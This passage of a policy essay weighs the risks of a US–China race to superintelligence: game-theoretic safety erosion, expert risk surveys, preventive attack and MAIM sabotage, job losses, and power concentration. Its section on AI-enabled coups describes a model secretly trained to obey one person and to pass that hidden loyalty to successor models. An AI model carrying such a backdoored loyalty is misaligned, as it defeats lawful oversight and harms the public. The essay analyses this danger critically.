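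### How a race wears down precautions

Safety work takes researchers, computing power and time that could go into building a stronger AI system. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this trade-off mathematically, and later critics of racing have drawn on it.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, which is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

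Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Each of *n* teams then has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. But the cut also makes its own AI more dangerous, which reduces its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at a safety level of *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or at complete safety if this exceeds 1. Safety therefore tends to fall as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises.

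The result changes if every team knows the others' capabilities. Say the leader is ahead of the second team by *Δ*. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under *s* − *Δ*, which would also be its chance of success. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). The two are equal when *s* = *Δ*/*e*, so this is the most safety the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. The limit rises with the size of the lead and falls as enmity grows.

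The table below applies the model's formulas with *µ* = 1. At this value, a team gains as much by dropping every precaution as it would by going from the weakest possible team to the strongest.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk of disaster if everybody knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
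| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

Nobody can measure enmity or the benefit of cutting corners on such a scale, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, although some safety work makes AI more reliable and so more useful. The model is still useful because it shows that teams can take terrible risks without being reckless or stupid. Every team in it fears disaster and weighs the danger correctly, yet two bitter rivals still end up with at least an even chance of catastrophe.

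In the model, teams that know more about each other can also be in more danger, because a leader that sees a rival close behind will cut its precautions. This is awkward for supporters of cooperation, who usually want more openness. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can make it harder for the teams to build the trust they need to agree to stop undercutting each other.

Secrecy creates another danger that the model leaves out. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025) argues that a military programme would prevent the open research needed to solve hard problems of control. OpenAI told the public about its July hack, so other laboratories could learn from it. A secret government project would probably have classified a similar accident, and its competitors might have repeated it. Companies already differ in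 how widely they share their models for outside testing. CBS News reported in September that Anthropic had not shared its Claude Mythos 5.1 model with testing bodies outside the United States, while OpenAI had let Britain's AI Security Institute test GPT-6 Astra before release.

Even developers who all want to be careful will disagree about what is safe, and the most optimistic will go ahead first. Suppose five laboratories each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is about 41%. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that counted 72 projects in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence, several of which dismissed safety concerns. Most of those projects will never come close to building it, because few organisations can afford enough compute. Still, an American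 laboratory can't protect the country by taking every precaution if another laboratory doesn't do the same.

### What experts estimate

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in one of six leading AI conferences or journals. 15% of those contacted took part. Besides forecasting when AI would outperform people, respondents were asked how likely it was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", though the wording of the question varied. The 661 asked about such an outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI gave a median probability of 10% and a mean of 19.4%. Another 1,321 were asked about AI advances in general and gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

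Those answers can't both be right. Losing control of AI is one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered the two questions, but Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so the wording probably explains much of the gap. They mention a related study in which college graduates' estimates of the risk differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. They also warn that AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting.

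Press reports reduced AI Impacts' survey of researchers to a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the median answer to each of the three versions of the extinction question was 5% or 10%, and that everyone who completed the survey also answered a similar question about extremely bad outcomes. The survey is good evidence that the concern was widespread among researchers in 2023, but it does little to show that the true probability is 5% rather than 1% or 20%.

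Two other survey answers complicate the case against racing. When asked what pace of global AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 38% of respondents chose faster and 35% chose slower. The median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of reaching their level, but 60% within thirty. If that is right, the sudden jump is unlikely, which weakens both the expectation of a decisive advantage and the argument Katzke and Futerman base on it. But these answers are three years old, and Anthropic now reports "early signs of potential acceleration" in AI research.

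More recent estimates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey that ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert saw a 10% chance that AI would cause such a catastrophe by 2100 if it could match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and a 2% chance if it was still only a capable assistant in 2030. Pessimists and optimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt.

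The difference between 2% and 10% can't be attributed to racing alone, though. AI in the fast scenario arrives sooner but is also much more capable in 2030, and the estimates cover misuse by people as well as loss of control. Measuring the effect of speed alone would have required survey questions about two scenarios in which AI reached the same capability at different speeds.

Some people inside the laboratories are more pessimistic. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which means making it pursue the goals that people intend. He was responding to the resignation of a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks,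 said that employees were generally more worried the more senior they were, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, suspected that some of the messaging was marketing before the two companies' stock market listings. A frightening product does sound powerful, but Coxon had already given up his job, and it is hard to see how Anthropic would attract investors by admitting that it has no plan for its most dangerous product. Bias more likely arises because people who expect AI to become extremely powerful are more inclined to work at such companies.

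### What the objections would have to show

Alignment may turn out to be easier than these researchers fear. Today's models mostly do what their users want, and Hubinger calls the risk from them low. Anthropic also rated it low in its August assessment, though International Business Times reports that the company was "less confident" of this than before. To justify racing, an optimist would have to show that methods which work on present models will still work on systems cleverer than the people checking them, and that developers could confirm this in the time a race allowed, before they relied on such a system. Nobody has shown either. Doing so would strengthen the case for racing, because the winner could expect to keep what it had won. Even a government determined to win therefore has good reason to fund alignment research.

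Sceptics can point to how widely the estimates vary. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who puts the risk at effectively zero, with Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%. It finds that many AI experts have had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety, which might explain some of the low estimates. Grace and colleagues also found higher estimates among people who had thought more about the risk. But people who were already worried are more likely to have spent time thinking about it, so this doesn't prove that learning more makes people more worried.

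Disagreement alone doesn't make the risk negligible. A government that thought LeCun was 90% likely to be right, and otherwise accepted a 10% risk of extinction, would still put the risk at 1%. For the United States, that is 3.4 million expected deaths, about eight times the number of Americans who died in the Second World War. A sceptic would have to show that the risk is much smaller, or that racing adds little to it. The second argument seems more promising, since only the extra risk from racing counts against racing, and neither survey included a question about it.

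Perhaps the most persuasive objection is that if somebody is going to build superintelligence, Americans are better off if a careful leader builds it than if a careless follower does. The formula *s* = *Δ*/*e* supports the view that a bigger lead leaves more room for precautions. But by the same formula, if each government comes to see its rival's victory as twice as bad, the same lead allows only half as much safety. Politicians who rally support for the race by describing a Chinese victory as intolerable may therefore be reducing the margin for safety that the lead was supposed to provide.

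The objection also holds only if the leader is actually more careful than its rivals. Coxon said that people at Anthropic think no one else will act responsibly, so they must build superintelligence themselves despite the risk. Any laboratory or government can reason this way, and if they all do, they will all go ahead. Outside testing could help settle which of them is right, and a leader that refused it would be asking the public to trust that it is careful without evidence.

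Finally, a careful leader that had built a safe superintelligence would have to prevent everyone else from building an unsafe one. Aschenbrenner expected the United States to use its strength to set up an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues reply that the United States would first have to reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, and then either intimidate China into accepting the regime or disarm China with acceptable losses.

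## Whether a race makes war or sabotage more likely

China would have its best chance of stopping an American superintelligence before it was built. If the winner of the race could overpower every rival, a government that expected to lose would have to act early or accept the winner's terms. Rendall and colleagues note that states have gone to war in the past when they feared that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. Political scientists call this preventive war, as distinct from pre-emption, in which a state strikes first because it believes an attack on it is imminent or under way.

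The United States could promise not to use superintelligence against China's government, but nobody could hold it to that promise once it was powerful enough to ignore everyone else. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains why the usual ways of making promises credible would work poorly. A penalty that looks large today might look trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer. A later president might also have different intentions, and the same president's intentions might change as dominance came within reach.

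The strength of the motive for an attack depends on what leaders believe. Suppose China's leaders thought permanent American domination would be as bad as nuclear war. If they put the chance of domination at 70% and expected an attack on American AI projects to halve it, they could accept an increase of up to 35 percentage points in the risk of nuclear war. If they put the chance of domination at 10%, they could accept an increase of only 5 points.

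*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by the RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash, sets out a fuller framework. According to Import AI (2025), a newsletter on AI research, it has four variables: how the balance of power will shift, how well preventive measures would work, what losses they would bring, and whether leaders think conflict is coming anyway. The risk is highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first state's advantage to last. A RAND exercise on a crisis over AGI suggests that such beliefs do affect how people respond. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the American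 government's normal procedures.

The final version of the RAND study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It also finds that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. If the United States won the race, it might therefore attack China to stop it from catching up. Aschenbrenner's plan could lead to this, since it relies on American superiority to impose a safety regime on China.

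### Less time and less certainty in a crisis

A race could also lead to a war that neither side planned. Rendall and colleagues expect it to speed up the automation of warfare, giving leaders less time to decide in a crisis. Some governments might even let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Several nations have given assurances that they won't, but the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating such decisions, and a weaker state losing ground might be tempted to copy it. AI might decide more rationally than a frightened leader, but it might also miss things that people grasp intuitively, and an enemy could trick it.

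Leaders would also find it harder to judge who was stronger. They can count planes and missiles, but they have to measure AI capabilities with imprecise tests. Even now, estimates of the American lead range from about six to nine months. A government could also enter a confrontation without knowing that enemy hackers had already broken into its systems. Each side might therefore believe that it would win. Fear of a disarming strike could make both sides quick to fire, even if superintelligence could never defeat a nuclear deterrent.

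Taiwan is an obvious place for such a crisis, because its factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims the island as its territory. Rendall and colleagues think a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war. Export controls may add to the danger. They keep the best chips away from China, so a blockade that shut Taiwan's factories would probably hurt American AI more than Chinese AI, and China could impose one without attacking American soil.

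A blockade would work slowly, though, because American companies already own millions of chips that would keep running. It would do little to stop a project only months from completion, so it makes more sense if China expects superintelligence in five years than if it expects it in six months. A blockade would also devastate China's own trade and might bring in the American navy.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

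Some strategists think the same fears could help keep the peace. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because each could destroy the other in return. Under MAIM, states watch one another's AI projects. If one state bids for dominance, its rivals sabotage the project before it is complete. Because each state knows this would happen, it has little reason to try.

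Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors think the world is already in roughly this position, because frontier AI depends on huge data centres that rivals can watch and damage. They deny calling for attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) later defended the idea in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that building superintelligence would invite attacks anyway and that MAIM would make those attacks more predictable. They want governments to discuss which projects would provoke sabotage, set up a ladder of responses from mild to severe, allow inspections, and avoid protecting data centres so heavily that rivals become alarmed.

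David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has examined whether the threat would work. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, which for AI amount to the following:

1. A state can't gain dominance without crossing a red line.
2. Its rivals can tell when it has crossed the line.
3. They can explain clearly where the line is.
4. They are able to carry out their threat.
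5. They are willing to do so.
6. The threatened harm outweighs what the state hopes to gain.
7. The state takes costs and benefits into account.

Abecassis thinks the red lines are the main weakness. Hendrycks's example of a red line is a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. But AI has been taking over more and more of that research, so there may be no single day when a laboratory crosses the line. A country could keep taking small steps, none serious enough to justify an attack. If a company trains a model to program well, the model will probably also get better at AI research, whether or not the company intended it. A foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance, and might find out too late if automated research led to dominance within weeks.

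Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the interval between automated research and superintelligence at months or years. They also argue that red lines needn't be precise. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. This is a good argument for being vague about the response, but everyone would notice if the American power grid went down, while a laboratory could automate its research without outsiders being sure that it had. Inspections would help, though Abecassis objects that the reasoning is circular, since a state would need a credible threat to get inspections and might need inspections to make its threat credible.

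Sabotage might not stop a rival's AI development. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a company could rebuild its data centres, move its training elsewhere or spread it over many sites. Developers could also restore a damaged model from an earlier saved copy. Abecassis notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have. In the war games he has seen, the United States and China sabotage each other's AI but neither stops the other.

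Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to bury easily, that security at most laboratories is lax, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Both sides expect sabotage to cause delay, so they disagree less than it seems. Abecassis thinks a delay is too small a threat to deter a country that hopes to dominate the world. But a six-month delay would erase a six-month lead, and with it the chance of getting far enough ahead to dominate. China would have to repeat the sabotage whenever the gap reopened and prevent the United States from sabotaging it in return.

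Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND make a different objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that halts its project gives up much the same thing as a state whose project is sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to halt. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state determined to race would still have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down and reveal its hostile intentions. This answer mostly supports MAIM as a way to slow a race. To deter a determined government, its rivals would probably have to threaten something it values more than its AI projects, and such threats are much more dangerous.

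Better security could also make war more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that if AI projects could resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, a rival that wanted to stop them would have only missiles left. Tighter security at American laboratories would protect the American lead from theft, but if China could neither steal American models nor hack American data centres, it would have fewer options short of war.

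### How China might respond to automated research

Suppose that in 2027 Chinese intelligence learns that an American laboratory has handed almost all its research to AI and is now advancing twice as fast as before. Beijing can't tell whether this will produce superintelligence in months, in years or not at all. It has at least five options and could combine them.

| Option | Possible gain | Main costs | Assumptions that favour it |
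|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Avoids a confrontation and gives time to see whether progress continues | China may act too late | Progress will be gradual, or nuclear weapons will still protect China |
| Spy | Better information and perhaps a copy of the model | Discovery, and too few chips to make full use of the copy | American security is weak, and a copy would keep China close behind |
| Launch a cyberattack | A delay, perhaps without proof of who caused it | Retaliation, and tighter American security afterwards | The damage would last, and Washington would not escalate |
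| Strike data centres | Probably a longer delay | Possible nuclear war, for a project that the United States could rebuild | Domination is near, almost certain and about as bad as nuclear war |
| Negotiate | A slowdown on both sides without a war | Limits on China's own AI, and time lost if Washington is stalling | Both governments fear the outcome, and each can check on the other |

Waiting and spying look best at first because they have few downsides and keep the other options open. Stealing the model might even remove the reason to attack, since China would be safer if it had something nearly as good. A reply defending MAIM, posted under Wildeford and Delaney's article, counts theft as a form of sabotage for this reason. As the signs became clearer, waiting would look more dangerous, and China's leaders would have to choose a cyberattack, negotiation or both. A limited cyberattack might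 show Washington that Beijing was serious, but it might also convince Washington that Beijing was an enemy.

A Chinese missile strike would make sense only under extreme assumptions. China's leaders would have to be confident that American AI was about to make them defenceless, that missiles would stop it for long enough to matter, and that the United States would not respond with a devastating war. The third assumption is especially doubtful. As Wildeford and Delaney note, the Trump administration said in 2018 that it might respond with nuclear weapons even to a cyberattack, if the damage were great enough.

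China's leaders might also want to stop the project because they thought the Americans would lose control of it. An American promise to respect Chinese sovereignty would not remove that fear, but evidence that the laboratory's safety methods worked might reduce it. If both governments shared the fear, they would have more reason to negotiate. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of games and concludes that risks such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for states to cooperate on nonproliferation.

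In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China did expect this, he sees a 60% chance that it would respond with attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months. If those attacks occurred, he sees a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these estimates give about a 25% chance that MAIM would slow AI in the way its supporters expect. They also imply a 17% chance that China would attack and the United States would refuse to back down, which is probably the most likely route to war.

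These are one researcher's guesses, and they are not really independent, because China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to retaliate. The attacks he considers range from hacking to high-altitude nuclear explosions meant to destroy electronics, and he thinks China would be much less likely to choose the more extreme ones. He expects China to begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate. His estimates are therefore compatible with the RAND finding that war is unlikely. He also says that attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish if fighting had already broken out over Taiwan.

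The United States could make the milder options more attractive. Patell and Guest point out that China might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one to threaten China's survival. If China's leaders thought each of these claims had a 50% chance of being true, given the ones before it, they would put the chance of such a threat at 12.5%. Halving any one of the three probabilities would halve the total. American policy can most easily affect the third, for example by writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how American models behave. Reassurance might only have to last until China caught up.

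### Reasons to doubt that anyone would attack

Nuclear powers have rarely attacked each other's weapons programmes. The United States did not attack the Soviet programme in the four years when only Americans had the bomb. American officials considered destroying China's nuclear facilities before its first test in 1964, and Soviet officials considered an attack in 1969, but neither country went ahead. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, and in 2025 both Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran, but Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons. Data centres have become targets in war. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in two Gulf states in March 2026, though it did so during an open conflict and the data centres were not on American soil.

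This record is the best reason to think that a missile strike on an American or Chinese data centre is unlikely. Training an AI model looks much less dangerous than building a bomb, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over it. The record is not conclusive, because a rival's first nuclear bombs did not usually threaten to leave a country permanently defenceless, as a rival's superintelligence might. Rendall and colleagues also point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and they think a government might take such a risk again if it could see that a rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion.

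A government might not see the threat from a rival's superintelligence in time, because officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's methods will lead to it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and military hackers already spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks as part of their job. That makes espionage and small-scale sabotage likely whatever political leaders believe. An attack that risked war would need those leaders' approval, so they would first have to be convinced that the threat was real.

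Disbelief may therefore help keep the peace, but it also makes governments careless about losing control of AI. Import AI describes the dilemma this creates for people who advise governments. Officials who learn how powerful AI could become may be more willing to attack, but if they learn it only during a crisis, they will have the same fears and much less time to think.

Sarah Kreps argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that a long, ambiguous period before AGI raises the risk of miscalculation, so faster development could make the world more stable. This would be true if AGI turned out to be less decisive than people feared, because rivals would find that out sooner. If AGI did give the winner a decisive advantage, faster development would instead leave less time for talks and bring forward the moment when the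 loser had most reason to attack.

Other researchers at RAND would rather prepare for the danger than threaten sabotage or try to win the race. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, so that it could survive whatever course AI took. A country that could withstand a shock would have less reason to attack out of fear. But China might see well-protected American data centres as preparation for a bid for dominance, so the United States would also have to offer China credible reassurance.

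## Effects of a race on stability at home

A government could reach superintelligence first, avoid a war, keep its AI under control and still do serious harm to its own country. Millions of people might lose their jobs faster than they could find new ones. The few people who controlled the system might use it to take power, or voters might turn against a project they had never agreed to. Prosperity and self-government are part of the national interest, so an American official has to count these harms even if China would suffer worse ones.

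A race would mainly affect how fast AI replaces workers, since companies could go on replacing them with today's models even if nobody trained a stronger one. Suppose AI eventually eliminated a fifth of America's roughly 160 million jobs. If that took twenty years, 1.6 million jobs would disappear each year, fewer than the roughly four million Americans who turn 65 annually. If it took four years, eight million would disappear each year. New jobs would appear in either case, but a fifty-year-old accountant can't retrain as an electrician in a few months.

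### Jobs in the United States

AI has not caused mass unemployment in the United States so far. In November 2026 unemployment fell to 4%, the lowest since January 2025, according to *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). But employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add 90,000. Unemployment fell because 178,000 people left the workforce. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) adds that the workforce shrank by a million over the year. Retirements and Trump's immigration crackdown explain much of this decline. With fewer people looking for work, AI could reduce the demand for labour somewhat without raising the unemployment rate.

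Layoffs are a more direct measure, though not a very reliable one. The consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that employers announce and records the reasons they give. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) puts the total for November at 75,321. Employers attributed 20,992 of those cuts to AI, more than sixteen times as many as in October, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). That brought the number attributed to AI for the year to 142,393, or about 13,000 a month. American employers lay off or dismiss around 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so the monthly average attributed to AI is less than 1% of that.

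AI's true effect on jobs could be smaller or larger than employers report. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, since investors would rather hear about automation than weak sales. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) questions whether the labour data support employers' claims. But a company that stops hiring graduates because AI can do their work doesn't have to announce it. The studies that 中财网 summarises find no mass unemployment from AI but a greater effect on people early in their careers.

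In Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), Andy Challenger, an executive at the consultancy, says that insurers and makers of consumer products now cite AI as a reason for layoffs, "not just technology companies". But employers announced 41% fewer job cuts overall in the first eleven months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025.

Unemployment figures also don't show who receives the income that AI generates. Labour's share of income, the part that goes to workers as pay and benefits rather than to owners as profit, could fall a long way while nearly everyone kept a job. Rainey reports that hourly wages rose 3% over the year while prices rose 3.7%, so an hour's pay bought slightly less. But the war in Iran has pushed up fuel prices, and these two figures don't show how much of the loss in buying power, if any, is due to AI.

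### Jobs in China

China has a worse problem with youth unemployment, but it began before the latest AI models arrived. In October 2026, 17.2% of people aged 16 to 24 were unemployed, not counting students, according to 聯合新聞網's *兩連降！大陸10月青年失業率降至17.2%* (2026). The overall urban rate was 5.1%. A year earlier the two rates were 17.3% and 5.1%, according to RTTNews' *China Urban Youth Unemployment Rate Falls* (2025). Youth unemployment usually peaks in late summer, when graduates start looking for work. Milliyet's *Çin'de genç işsizlik oranı eylülde azaldı* (2026) puts the rate at 18.9% in August of both years, the highest since China changed how it counts youth unemployment in December 2023.

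Chinese companies adopted a lot of AI that year, and youth unemployment hardly moved. AI may have destroyed jobs that other growth replaced, but the published rates show no sudden shock. High youth unemployment in China has other causes. A record 12.7 million students were due to graduate in 2026, and the government set its lowest growth target since 1991, according to The Straits Times' *As employment pressures grow, China turns to AI to create new jobs* (2026).

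The Chinese Communist Party treats unemployment as a political danger. The government's employment plan for 2026 to 2030 links jobs to the country's lasting stability and makes avoiding mass unemployment a minimum requirement. The Party survived mass layoffs in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when state companies shed more than 25 million workers, many of whom protested. But private companies and export factories were growing quickly then and could hire some of them. If AI replaced workers across most industries at once, there might be no comparable source of new jobs.

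Beijing wants companies to adopt AI quickly but dismiss few people. China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), called for faster adoption in almost every industry. In October 2026 it issued 18 measures to limit the damage to employment. *What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses?* (Rai, 2026) describes an "unemployment buffer period", in which a company introducing AI on a large scale would warn affected workers and help them retrain or find other work. Officials are to assess job losses from some AI projects in advance and be cautious about AI in industries that employ many people. The government also added AI to the risks covered by its system for preventing mass unemployment, according to 聯合新聞網's *AI搶飯碗！陸開發AI新職缺 管控失業*.

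The government only encourages companies to try the buffer period, so it may change little. A bigger safety net would cost more. The Star's *China wants AI to flourish, but not at the expense of jobs* (2026) reports that Liu Qingfeng, a technology executive and member of China's legislature, has proposed public insurance against job losses from AI. The economist Cai Fang recommends better welfare and changes to household registration, the system that ties many public services to a person's home town. Migrant workers often have little support where they live, so they would be especially exposed.

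Chinese courts have gone further than the guidelines. In a case from Hangzhou, a company employed a man named Zhou to check the output of AI models. When AI took over the checking, the company offered him a lower position with his monthly pay cut from 25,000 yuan to 15,000, and dismissed him when he refused. Thubron, in *A Chinese court just ruled companies can't fire workers*, explains that Chinese law allows dismissal after a "major change in objective circumstances". The court held that adopting AI was the company's own choice and didn't qualify. According to Chen and Qin, in *Chinese Courts Rule Companies Cannot Fire Workers Simply to Replace Them*, the court published the ruling as a typical case on April 28, 2026.

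A court in Guangzhou reached a similar decision about a graphic designer and awarded him 35,000 yuan on top of the 41,000 his employer had already paid. The total was about $11,000, which many companies would willingly pay to replace a designer. In Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026), Eli Friedman, a labour scholar at Cornell University, says the Chinese state lacks the capacity and the interest to enforce its labour laws rigorously. Most American workers have even less legal protection, because their employers can generally dismiss them for any reason the law doesn't forbid. But they can form independent unions and vote out a government that ignores them.

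### Who would control a superintelligence

Katzke and Futerman argue that an American victory in the race could endanger American democracy, though supporters of a race often say it would protect democracy from dictatorship. A company's managers, the head of a government project or part of the national security establishment might control a system that could overpower other states. They would then have a decisive advantage over Congress, the courts and the public, who would have to rely on their goodwill.

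Anyone who wants to seize power today needs many helpers. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024 and sent troops to the parliament, many soldiers were slow to carry out their orders, and lawmakers gathered and rejected the decree within hours. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove the need for such helpers by doing the work of soldiers and officials. A president could replace them with AI systems that obeyed only the president. Someone at an AI laboratory could secretly train a model to be loyal to that person, and the model might pass this loyalty on to models it helped to build. Or a small group could keep the most capable model for itself and use it to do the work of thousands of hackers and strategists.

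A president could use AI to seize power at home before AI was powerful enough for one country to dominate another, because Congress, unlike a nuclear-armed country, has no nuclear deterrent against a president whose AI systems run the army.

Katzke and Futerman think that liberal democracy would be unlikely to survive an American victory in the race, which is more than their argument shows. The American army could already overpower Congress, but it doesn't, partly because thousands of officers would have to cooperate and most would refuse. The United States could try to build similar safeguards into AI. Developers could train models to refuse unlawful orders, as soldiers should, and the government could require several officials to approve any dangerous use. Congress and the courts could have their own access to models as capable as the president's, and outside auditors could look for hidden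 loyalties. But these safeguards take time, and people outside the project would have to check them, while Katzke and Futerman expect a race to be hurried and secret.

The way a country races also affects who holds power. A secret government project would give all the power to a few people. Several private companies competing, as American companies do now, would spread it more widely, at least until one pulled far ahead. An agreement to limit the race can concentrate power too. If governments licensed only one or two advanced projects, whoever ran them would be extremely powerful, so any such agreement would need the same safeguards.

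An American leader who used AI to seize power would be breaking the constitution, whereas the Chinese Communist Party already has a monopoly on power and wants to keep it. The Party distrusts any centre of power it doesn't control. In 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the stock market listing of the financial company Ant Group days after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised them. A private company that controlled a superintelligence would worry the Party far more, and the Party would almost certainly take charge of the system.

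A group that took power could use AI to strengthen its rule. AI can watch and censor far more people than human police can, and it won't hesitate as some people do. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but an automated force might have no one in a position to refuse.

The Party's leaders could still have reason to fear one another. In October 2025 the Party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, one of the two vice-chairmen of the commission that runs the armed forces. A leader who trusts his generals so little might welcome an AI system that obeyed only him. His colleagues would have good reason to fear such a system, because he would no longer need them.

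Large job losses could make it easier to concentrate power in either country. A Harvard economist writing in Business Standard in August 2026 warned that governments often use social instability to expand their authority in the name of restoring order. The public might willingly accept AI surveillance and emergency powers from a president facing riots over unemployment. Unemployment insurance may therefore help protect the constitution as well as incomes.

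### Public consent

In polls, most Americans say they would accept slower progress in exchange for safety. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults in late September and early October 2025, 64% said either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute campaigns for a ban, and few people would say they wanted something unsafe. Respondents also didn't have to say what the United States should do if China went ahead.

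Gallup, working with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that wants the United States to lead in AI, asked a more demanding question in a survey of 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025. Respondents had to choose between keeping rules on AI safety and data security, even if that slowed development, and developing AI as fast as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent preferred the rules and 9% preferred speed. But 79% also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Many Americans therefore want their country to be both ahead and careful, and neither survey shows which they would give up if they couldn't have both.

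People also worry about jobs. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 American adults in August 2025, 71% were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. The employment data didn't support nearly that much pessimism, then or now. But a government can lose public consent because of what people expect, well before it happens.

Roussel and colleagues think the perceived risk of AI is rising, which would make a moratorium more likely. The polls they cite are weak evidence of a trend. In 2023, 43% of respondents to a YouGov poll were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction, and about 60% supported a six-month pause. The 64% figure from 2025 came from a different question, so comparing it with the 2023 figures doesn't measure a change in opinion.

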